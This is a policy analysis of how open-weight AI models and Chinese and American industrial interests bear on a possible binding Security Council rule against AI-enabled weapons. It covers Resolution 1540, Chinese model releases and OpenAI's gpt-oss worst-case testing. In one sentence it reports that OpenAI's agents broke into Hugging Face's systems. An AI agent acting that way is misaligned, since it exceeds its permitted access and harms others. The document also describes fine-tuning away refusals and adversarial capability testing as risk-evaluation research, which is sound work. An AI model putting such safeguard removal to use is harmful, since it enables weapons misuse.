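# Open-weight AI models and industrial policy as obstacles to binding international controls

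## Open-weight models, the veto, and what a binding rule could require

An open-weight model is an AI system whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change it. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. The United States wants American models to replace them.

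The spread of such models now concerns diplomats as well as companies. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, proposed a ban on AI bioweapons to the Council. The Council can impose duties on every UN member state, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. Whether an interest in open models would lead any of the five to block a binding rule on dangerous AI depends partly on how models work and partly on how the Council makes law.

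### Weights, and why a published file stays published

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images or code and gradually adjust billions of these weights until the model's predictions improve. When a user types a question, a computer combines the words with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce the answer. Anyone who has the file of weights can therefore run the model without the training data or the machines that trained it, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on AI risks.

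The same review sorts models into seven levels by how much the developer shares. At the first level, the developer keeps the model entirely to itself. At the second, people can use the model only through a particular application. At the third, customers' software can reach it through an API, an online interface that takes requests and returns answers, and at the fourth, customers can also adapt the model over the API. These four levels count as closed because the weights stay on the developer's computers. At the fifth, the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. The developer also releases the training data and code only at the last two levels, one with restrictions on use and one without. Most open models stop at published weights, so "open source" describes them only loosely.

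CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) compares an open-weight model to a blueprint and a closed one to a finished product. The comparison is a little misleading, since the weights are the finished product. The developer usually keeps back the blueprint, meaning the data and code needed to rebuild the model.

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider of a closed model keeps control of it after release. The provider can read incoming requests, block some of them, suspend a customer, repair a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. Khawam (2026) gives an example in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched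 both models off for all customers worldwide.

No developer could carry out such an order for weights it had already published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Deletion does little to stop a determined person, who can use a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

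Built-in safeguards also hold up poorly. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train the refusals away. This further training, called fine-tuning, is also how a hospital or a law firm adapts a model to its own work, so a developer cannot easily prevent harmful fine-tuning while allowing useful fine-tuning.

Many users want open models because the developer does not control them. A company can keep confidential data on its own machines, and researchers can study systems they could not afford to build. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face said, according to CNN, that the guardrails in closed models had forced it to use a Chinese open-weight model to diagnose the attack and defend itself.

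Because no one can recall model weights once they are published, a rule on them has to apply to the developer before publication or to the user afterwards.

### How the Security Council binds states, and how one member can stop it

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The Security Council can bind UN members without a new treaty, because Article 25, in Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, commits them to accept and carry out its decisions. Under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then order measures, including those that involve no armed force (Article 41), and decide whether all members or only some must carry them out (Article 48).

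Whether a Security Council resolution binds states depends largely on its verbs. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges states to do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but when the Council "calls upon" them to act, it is generally urging them. Negotiators who cannot agree on a duty can often still agree on "calls upon", and a resolution may contain both verbs.

The Council has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Any decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour and, in the words of Article 27, "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a vote against by any of the five defeats the text. All five have used this veto, according to the United Nations' page on the Council's *voting system*. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the resolution passes if nine others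 support it. Even when all five vote in favour, a resolution needs the votes of four elected members.

Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement, but the Charter has no such rule for Chapter VII. A permanent member whose own companies would bear the cost of a binding resolution on AI may therefore vote on it, and veto it. The veto does not apply to procedural matters, such as whether to hold a meeting, which any nine votes can decide. This makes it much easier for the Council to discuss AI than to adopt binding rules on it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Council meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and April 2025, the first promoted by Britain and the second by the United States, and records "No voting" for all three.

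### What Resolution 1540 already requires

The closest precedent for a binding rule on AI and weapons of mass destruction is *Resolution 1540*, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. Its preamble affirms that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security, the finding that Article 39 of the UN Charter requires. The Council then acted under Chapter VII. The first three operative paragraphs, which all begin with "Decides", contain the resolution's main obligations.

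In paragraph 1, the Council forbade states from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons or their means of delivery. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in such activities.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to pass and enforce laws against the same conduct by non-state actors. The laws must also cover attempting, assisting or financing that conduct, and taking part in it as an accomplice.

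Paragraph 3 requires states to set up domestic controls over the weapons and "related materials", meaning what people use to make them. States must account for these items, secure and physically protect them, police their borders against trafficking, and run export controls with penalties for violations. Chatham House, the London policy institute, pointed out in a commentary that this paragraph is not limited to private entities, although the resolution as a whole mainly concerns them.

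The text does not mention AI, but some of it would still apply. Paragraph 2 already obliges every state to outlaw a group's development of a biological weapon, whether or not the group uses a chatbot. It is less clear whether model weights could count as "related materials". The definition includes technology that could be used to design or produce the weapons, but only if a multilateral treaty or arrangement covers it or a state has put it on a national control list. A model that meets neither condition falls outside the definition, even if it can provide detailed information about pathogens.

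The Council also let each government decide, for the most part, what counted at home as the "appropriate effective" laws and controls it asked for. A government with an open-model industry might find the resolution's preamble useful, since it says that preventing proliferation "should not hamper international cooperation in materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes". The same sentence adds that peaceful goals should not be used as a cover for proliferation.

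### Five duties, from lightest to heaviest

An AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could require very little or a great deal. The table sets out five possible duties, ordered by how much each would restrict a developer that wants to publish its weights. The clauses are illustrative.

| Duty | What a clause could order every state to do |
|---|---|
| Punish misuse | Make it a crime for any non-state actor to use an AI model to develop, make, acquire or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or to help another person do so. |
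| Secure unreleased weights | Make developers protect the weights of their advanced unpublished models against theft, to an agreed standard, and report any theft to a committee of the Council within 72 hours. |
| Test before release | Forbid the release of an advanced model, as a download or an online service, until an approved laboratory has tested how far it helps with such weapons, both with its safeguards and without them. |
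| License publication | Forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, unless a national authority has granted a licence. |
| Limit dangerous capabilities | Forbid the release of any model, open or closed, that gives a non-specialist substantial help towards such a weapon beyond what existing tools already give. |

The duty to punish misuse would add the least to existing law, because paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already covers most of the conduct. Amodei's proposed ban would fall under this duty if it covered only the weapons and the people who make them. Developers could keep publishing models unless a national court decided that publishing one amounted to assisting someone who misused it. Enforcement would be difficult. The provider of a closed model may notice a suspicious series of requests, but with a downloaded model only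 the user would have a record of them.

A duty to secure unreleased weights carries over the demand in paragraph 3 that states account for sensitive items and guard them. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards as easily as any user of an open model, and the stolen model would probably be more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some remedies, such as securing the supply of hardware, would take years. For a company that publishes its models, the duty ends at release, so it would burden open developers much less than closed ones.

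A binding rule would first require open developers to test their models before release. Early testing matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because a closed model's provider can test again later and change the service. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise argues that because release is irreversible, everything a developer does beforehand matters more. The test also has to be harder, since testers must fine-tune the model as an attacker would and see what it can then do. In August 2026 the American government's review of advanced models was voluntary and excluded open models, people familiar with the matter told CNN.

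The clause in the table requires developers to test a model but would still let them publish it if the tests showed alarming capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for closing that gap by tying each release to concrete, testable safety criteria and deferring it if the model fails them. A testing rule that let a government forbid publication based on the results would be a form of licensing.

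If developers needed a licence to release a model's weights, a refusal would keep that model closed, though the developer could still sell access through an API. The hard part is deciding which models need a licence. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a convenient criterion because a developer can count it before release, and several laws already use it as a threshold. But it measures danger only indirectly. Through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, a developer can reproduce some of a stronger model's abilities with a fraction of the compute and stay under that threshold. A national authority would grant the licences, so it could use them for trade policy as easily as for safety.

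Limiting capabilities is the heaviest duty because it would apply to models of every size and no licence could excuse a breach. It would be harder on open models than closed ones, even if the rule treated them alike. The provider of a closed model can leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and put filters around them, but the developer of an open model has to ensure that the knowledge is absent or stays inaccessible after hostile fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the data can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It may also make the model worse at legitimate biology.

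Some companies have begun to limit their models' capabilities without any international rule requiring it, though only for cyberattacks and not for weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese company Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, as Ding and Anderson (2026) report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

The phrase "beyond what existing tools already give" in the last clause refers to marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already possible. A regulator who ignored marginal risk would forbid models that give people no new information, but one who relied on it alone could approve a long series of releases that are each slightly more dangerous than the last and together add a lot of risk.

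### The claim in four premises

The expectation that industrial interests would lead to a veto is an argument with four parts:

1. The permanent members gain from open releases.
2. A binding duty would take that gain away.
3. They would value the gain above the security that the duty would add.
4. Any one of them can block the text.

The first three premises give a government a motive to block a binding rule, and the fourth gives it the opportunity. The motive exists only if all three hold for the same government and the same duty. If China gained from open models and only Russia thought little of the added security, the argument would fail for both. But the argument needs only one permanent member for which all four premises hold. Five members and five duties make twenty-five combinations, and the answer may differ among them.

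China's releases of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi and Washington's campaign for American open models are the most direct evidence on whether the permanent members gain from open-weight models. The stakes of France, Britain and Russia show whether the gain extends beyond the two leaders. France has a national developer of open models in Mistral, while Britain and Russia need closer examination.

Whether a duty would remove the gain depends on what it requires and who else is bound by it. A developer could pass a required test and publish as planned, so the experience with OpenAI's gpt-oss models and their Chinese rivals is relevant. American legal controls are also relevant because they show what kind of restriction reaches a published file. If one country alone restricts its open models, it loses customers to its competitors. A rule for everyone would remove that penalty, but it would still hurt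 the leader in open models more than the leader in closed ones.

How members weigh gain against security is the hardest of the four to observe. The gpt-oss evidence helps show how much security is at stake, and China's draft export controls of October 2026 show what one government might give up for it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in November 2026 of an "uncontrolled race" over AI driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry, as Yeni Safak reported in *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. His remarks describe the pressure on governments, but not how any of them would respond to a draft resolution.

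Article 27 gives the Council's permanent members the power to block a binding rule. The best evidence of whether they would use it is what members said when the Council met on AI in September 2026. A veto would not by itself show that a member was protecting its open-weight developers, because governments also disagree about whether the Council should deal with AI at all, and a member with no such developers could vote no on those grounds. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025 that took no position on AI governance. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, attributes its careful wording to the disagreement over the Council's role.

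## China's open releases: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

China is the strongest case for the premise that a permanent member gains from open-weight models. Between January 2025 and November 2026, its companies published a series of models that many developers abroad adopted, and its leaders began to present open models as something China offers the world. Whether Beijing would use its veto to protect these releases depends on who gains from them, how much, and whether the companies would keep publishing anyway.

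### From R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that it performed as well as OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed model. R1 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, according to TestingCatalog's *Open source DeepSeek R1 challenges OpenAI's o1 in advanced benchmarks*. It uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a very large model much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

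DeepSeek wrote its own licence terms for earlier models but released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The company said that non-standard licences made extra work for developers (announcement in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*). It also allowed customers to train their own models on R1's outputs and published six smaller models distilled from R1 that need far less hardware.

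Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, followed in July 2025 with Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Z.ai, which trades in China as Zhipu AI, published GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's size as 744 billion parameters, about twice that of GLM-4.5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, again under the MIT licence. An article in the National Law Review reports that the US government's model testers thought GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time.

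DeepSeek released V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, in April 2026. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new models, thought it was the largest open-weight model yet (Willison 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). It held that place for about three months, until Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, promised the weights by 27 July (*Kimi K3 Tech Blog*), and met that deadline. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes.

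| Released | Model | Developer | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | Open weights, MIT licence |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | Open weights, MIT licence with a branding clause |
| September 2025 | First trillion-parameter Qwen | Alibaba | About 1 trillion | Closed |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | Open weights, MIT licence |
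| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Open weights, MIT licence |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Open weights, Moonshot's own licence |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | Closed |

Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, differs from the other two developers. It built its Qwen family by publishing many models with only a few billion parameters, which can run on modest hardware. It has treated its largest models differently.

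Moonshot's terms have become stricter. K2's licence required only that very large commercial products display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The K3 licence, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, keeps that rule and adds that a company selling access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars in any twelve months. DeepSeek went the other way in 2025, replacing its own licence with a standard one, so there's no single Chinese approach to licensing.

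### Why a company gives away a costly model

Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, partly because of American export controls. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and sales resumed only in July. According to iFeng's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), Moonshot has said that it trained K3 with limited computing power and that new methods made its use of that power about 2.5 times more efficient. One of the speed tests Moonshot published ran on H20 chips.

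The chip shortage also limits how many customers a developer can serve, because each request occupies a chip until the model finishes answering. If the weights are public, a hosting company in Tokyo or Virginia can run the model on its own chips, and the developer gains users it could not have served itself. That this is a reason for releasing weights is an inference from the companies' position. Moonshot said it wanted to make models easier to deploy and give researchers tools to reuse.

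Many foreign customers would also hesitate to send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers, and they can avoid doing so by running a downloaded model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes open release as giving up revenue in return for trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition. Holding the weights removes the most obvious worry, about where the data goes, but users still can't easily find out what the developer trained into the model. Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 gave foreign customers a reason to worry about American APIs as well.

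Low prices also attract users to these models. Under the MIT licence, any host can sell access to a model without paying its developer, so hosts compete and the price falls towards the cost of running the computers. This hurts the developer's margin, but it is worse for rivals that have to justify a much higher price for a closed model. In April 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5.

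K3's prices suggest what happens when a developer limits that competition. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven hosts offered the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Willison found that most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. One day's prices prove little, but they are what we would expect if the larger hosts needed Moonshot's agreement.

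Publishing a model may also attract engineers, who can inspect a company's work before they apply for a job there, though this effect is hard to measure. The effect on reputation is easier to see. R1 made DeepSeek known around the world, and at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 a woman on Moonshot's stand told a visitor that K3 was "the next DeepSeek moment".

Finally, outsiders improve what a company publishes. GLM-5 uses an attention method that DeepSeek developed, which lets the model handle long documents at lower cost. Its developers list five open-source programs that can run it, along with instructions for Huawei's Ascend chips, so Chinese chipmakers benefit from having a good model to adapt. But DeepSeek's method also helped a direct competitor, and a company with a clear lead would have less reason to share.

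### How the companies earn money, and why Alibaba closed its best models

Most of these companies sell access to the same models they give away. DeepSeek opened a paid API for R1 on the day it published the weights, charging 2.19 dollars per million output tokens. Z.ai charged 3.20 dollars for GLM-5 and also sold programmers subscriptions at 27 to 216 dollars a quarter, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Moonshot's best open model, K3, is no longer especially cheap. It costs 15 dollars per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic charged in April for its mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

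Customers pay because running a large model is difficult. K3's weights alone take up more than 1.5 terabytes, and a company must keep them loaded across many expensive chips whether or not anyone is using the model. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, told investors in spring 2026 that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were gradually moving to cloud APIs. He added that Z.ai no longer needed open source to become known abroad, Hwang reported in the South Korean outlet DigitalToday, citing the *South China Morning Post*.

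Alibaba had more to gain from closing its models because it runs a large cloud business. Around the start of April 2026 it released three proprietary models in three days, as OODA Loop's *Alibaba Unveils Third Closed-Source AI Model in Focus on Profit* summarises. They included Qwen3.6-Plus, aimed at coding, and Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, images, audio and video. The previous Omni model had been open, and Alibaba Cloud said it closed the new one because the series was relatively unpopular with developers on Hugging Face. Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, said that building the best flagship always came first and that releasing smaller, less competitive models wasn't urgent. Shopifreaks' *Alibaba launches two closed-source AI models* (2026), a weaker source, attributes the move to closed models to competition from ByteDance in China's cloud market.

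Alibaba's reasons for releasing some Qwen models and withholding others are commercial. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that the company continued to publish mid-sized models, such as Qwen3.6-27B, but withheld the weights of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max and began charging for its Qwen Code tool. The free smaller models bring developers to Qwen, and some of them later pay for the large one.

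Accounts differ on when Alibaba began keeping its top models closed. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar who edits the DigiChina project, dates the first closed top model to spring 2026 in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. But Hwang reports that Alibaba had already kept its first trillion-parameter model closed in September 2025. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, with earlier open flagships, but overlooks the two earlier closed Max models.

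Alibaba's motives for Qwen4-Max are harder to separate. The company again promised smaller open versions, which fits its earlier commercial pattern. But it also introduced stronger security measures after a series of incidents raised concern about open models and cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. A month earlier, Beijing had proposed export controls that could cover models of that size. Security concerns and export controls were less pressing in spring, so the April decisions are better evidence of what Alibaba wants.

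### How widely people use the models

Both promoters and American critics of Chinese AI cite large figures for its spread. These figures count different things, and few come with an explanation of how they were calculated.

Downloads are the most common measure of adoption. The *National Law Review* puts Qwen above one billion, without specifying the period or the sites counted. *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (Global Times, 2026) reports that an official of China's industry ministry gave a cumulative total of more than ten billion for all Chinese open-source models, but it gives no method either. The two figures are hard to reconcile because Bloomberg calls Qwen the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. If Qwen has about one billion downloads, the other Chinese families would need nine billion between them, with each below Qwen. The ministry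 probably counts more sites, or counts repeated downloads that Hugging Face leaves out.

Download totals on Hugging Face favour Alibaba, with its many small Qwen models, over Moonshot AI. On the listing for Moonshot's *Kimi-K2* (2025) family, last updated in November 2025, K2-Thinking had about 220,000 downloads and K2-Instruct about 96,000. Hugging Face normally shows downloads over the past month. These numbers are small for a trillion-parameter model with an international reputation, but few people own the hardware to run one, and a single host that downloads it may serve thousands of customers. A student who tries a small Qwen model on three laptops may be counted three times.

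Growth rates can also be misleading. The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek recorded a rise of nearly 1,000 per cent in downloads since January 2025, but the starting figure was small because R1 only came out that month.

Another measure of adoption is the number of derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging existing ones. The *National Law Review* reports that Qwen is the base for roughly 40 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face, and Hwang says that it has more derivatives than Google's and Meta's models combined. Derivatives are better evidence of dependence than downloads, because a developer who has adapted one model family has a reason to stay with it. But a derivative may be only a brief experiment, and Hugging Face mostly relies on uploaders to declare the parent model.

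The most quoted figure for actual use is that Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026. OpenRouter is only one intermediary, so the figure leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and everyone who runs a model on their own machines. It also includes closed Chinese models as well as open ones. A share of tokens is also not a share of spending, since at April's prices an output token from GPT-5.5 cost more than eight times as much as one from DeepSeek V4-Pro. The figure is evidence that price-conscious developers like Chinese models, but not that most of the world's AI runs on them.

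The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that American businesses account for 30 to 46 per cent of enterprise use of Chinese open models through such services. This differs from the share of American use that goes to Chinese models.

Japan is a close American ally, but its government has helped pay for national models built on Chinese weights. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as the country's largest model, with some money from Geniac, the government's AI programme. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* recounts that people who inspected the model's configuration files found it was built on DeepSeek V3. Abeja, another Japanese developer with Geniac funding, built its model on Qwen. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, also moved to a Qwen3 base.

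These countries depend on China less than a customer of a closed service depends on its provider. Rakuten already has its copy of DeepSeek V3, and Beijing can't take it back. But Rakuten doesn't have the next version, and a base model loses value quickly when developers release a better one every few months.

### What the state directs and what it praises

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that China "actively promotes open source development" and would work with other countries on it, according to China Daily. A year later, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). The speech made openness the first of four principles and called on countries "to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", but it gave no instructions to companies.

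In the speech, Xi also mentioned two domestic programmes that people often cite as evidence of a state plan. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, is the government's outline for the economy, and the AI Plus initiative aims to spread AI through industry and services. Xi credited AI Plus with helping to build a healthy environment for AI companies but did not connect either programme to the publication of weights. The programmes and open weights are still linked in practice, because a factory can adapt a free model without paying a fee for every request. The industry ministry says AI has now reached more than 30 per cent of China's major large and medium-sized enterprises.

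Other parts of the government have gone beyond praise. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that an official at the same conference said China would "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world". The state doesn't make the leading models, so it can keep that promise only if the companies continue to publish. Homeland Security Newswire also notes that the planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that the national standards body began drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. Such rules would let officials influence what companies publish without ordering them to publish.

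The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese state initiative. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders. Seven more states, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent, Shanghai-based organisation that will promote cooperation on AI and its governance. The ministry's summary doesn't mention open models.

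Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China nevertheless sees WAICO as a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. She writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the popularity of China's open tools gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on them. She notes that earlier Chinese attempts to found technology bodies had little success, and says she will not believe in this one until it has a broader range of members.

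Xi's language could support either side of a Security Council argument over a rule against publishing weights. He called for laws against malicious use and for AI that stays under human control, and he recognised the UN's role. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and a Chinese diplomat could make that objection to such a rule.

### What a licensing duty would cost Beijing

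Under a duty to license publication, a Chinese authority would decide whether DeepSeek and Moonshot could publish their models. Beijing could approve every application, so the duty alone would restrict them little. The main restrictions would come from whatever the Council added to make the licences effective, such as common criteria, committee review, or a waiting period that slowed companies used to releasing a model every few months.

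The threshold matters as much as the procedure, because a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the illustrative clause, might spare most of China's current open models. A common rule of thumb estimates the main phase of training at six operations per active parameter per token of training data. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifteenth of the limit. The estimate leaves out later training and failed runs, but they would have to use more than ten times as much compute to close the gap. Qwen4-Max has 71 billion active parameters, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, and by the same calculation would need more than 230 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

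It would not spare them for long. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba said in September 2026 it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Negotiators could also choose a lower threshold, or count parameters, as Beijing's draft controls do. The small Qwen models that account for so many downloads and derivatives would probably stay below any threshold aimed at dangerous systems, so China would keep the influence it gets from them.

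China would lose most if licensing became a lasting ban on publishing its strongest models. On the Trivium China Podcast, Schaefer argued that companies everywhere want cheap AI they can control, and that Chinese developers are almost the only ones supplying it. She said a permanent ban on exporting open models would mean "ceding the most momentum China has ever gained". She was discussing a ban by Beijing alone, which would hurt China more than a rule that also bound American developers.

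Companies would bear this loss first, and the evidence suggests that they, more than the state, decided whether to release models openly. DeepSeek published R1 six months before Li endorsed open source on behalf of the government. Companies under the same government have also chosen differently: DeepSeek and Z.ai use the MIT licence, Moonshot charges large hosts, Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and ByteDance's leading products are closed. Webster reasoned that Alibaba was following company strategy, not an official order, because DeepSeek and Moonshot published new flagships after Alibaba had closed its own. He also pointed out that the government could limit open releases but had not, which suggested that officials tolerated them.

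Some evidence points the other way. Moonshot announced K3 on the day that the 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement, and DigiChina's introduction to its forum called the release "seemingly coordinated" with the week's official events. But a company would also have commercial reasons to release a new model at the country's largest AI conference, so the timing doesn't prove coordination.

If the companies decide whether to release their models openly, Beijing's stake in open weights may shrink without any formal decision. Training costs rise with every generation, and Schaefer expects that to make closed models more tempting. Alibaba already keeps its flagships closed, and Zhang says that Z.ai can do without the publicity of open releases. If China's leading companies stopped publishing their best models, Beijing would give up little by agreeing to require licences for publication. It would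 still have to explain itself to the developing countries to which the state itself has offered open models.

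## How dangerous open models are: gpt-oss and its Chinese rivals

Weighing a binding rule means comparing what China would lose with how much danger the rule would remove. That danger depends on what people can do with an open model that they couldn't do without one. OpenAI tried to measure this in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that also suited Washington's campaign for American alternatives to Chinese models.

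### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Before Wallace, Watkins and colleagues published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), developers of open models had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that refusal rates describe a model only as its developer releases it. People can remove the safeguards trained into a published model, so its refusal rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with it.

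OpenAI researchers tested how dangerous the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could become in an attacker's hands. They trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with models that people could already use. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. That sounds more like a well-funded organisation than a lone extremist, so the test was demanding.

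The researchers judged the result on OpenAI's own scale, on which a model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. They used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below that level, as a reference point. They also compared the result with three open models from China: the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

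The biology tests were written questions. In some, the model had to find a mistake in a laboratory protocol or explain why an experiment had failed. Others covered practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. On four such tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 once, by one point, and scored lower on the other three. It outscored human experts on long written answers but did worse than them at finding mistakes in protocols.

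The comparison with Chinese models is less reassuring, because the modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model. On one set of troubleshooting questions that scientists wrote from their own laboratory work, even the unmodified version had a statistically significant lead. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests and found the modified model about level with o3 and roughly three to five points ahead of R1 with web access.

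The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. No version outperformed o3, and every model scored zero in OpenAI's simulated computer networks unless the researchers gave it hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High in either field. The card also reports that another open model already matched or came close to gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests.

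OpenAI's researchers gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the Chinese models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and they accepted that a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI was also judging a release that it wanted to make. SecureBio's tests are a partial check on OpenAI's judgment, but SecureBio finished them before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out.

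### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight in deciding to release gpt-oss than in its earlier releases, because it could do so little about misuse once the weights were public. If an attacker can already download Kimi K2, another model of similar ability gives them little new. Withholding gpt-oss would have deprived legitimate users of a good American model while barely hindering the attacker. The same reasoning discourages governments from restricting their own developers while foreign ones keep publishing.

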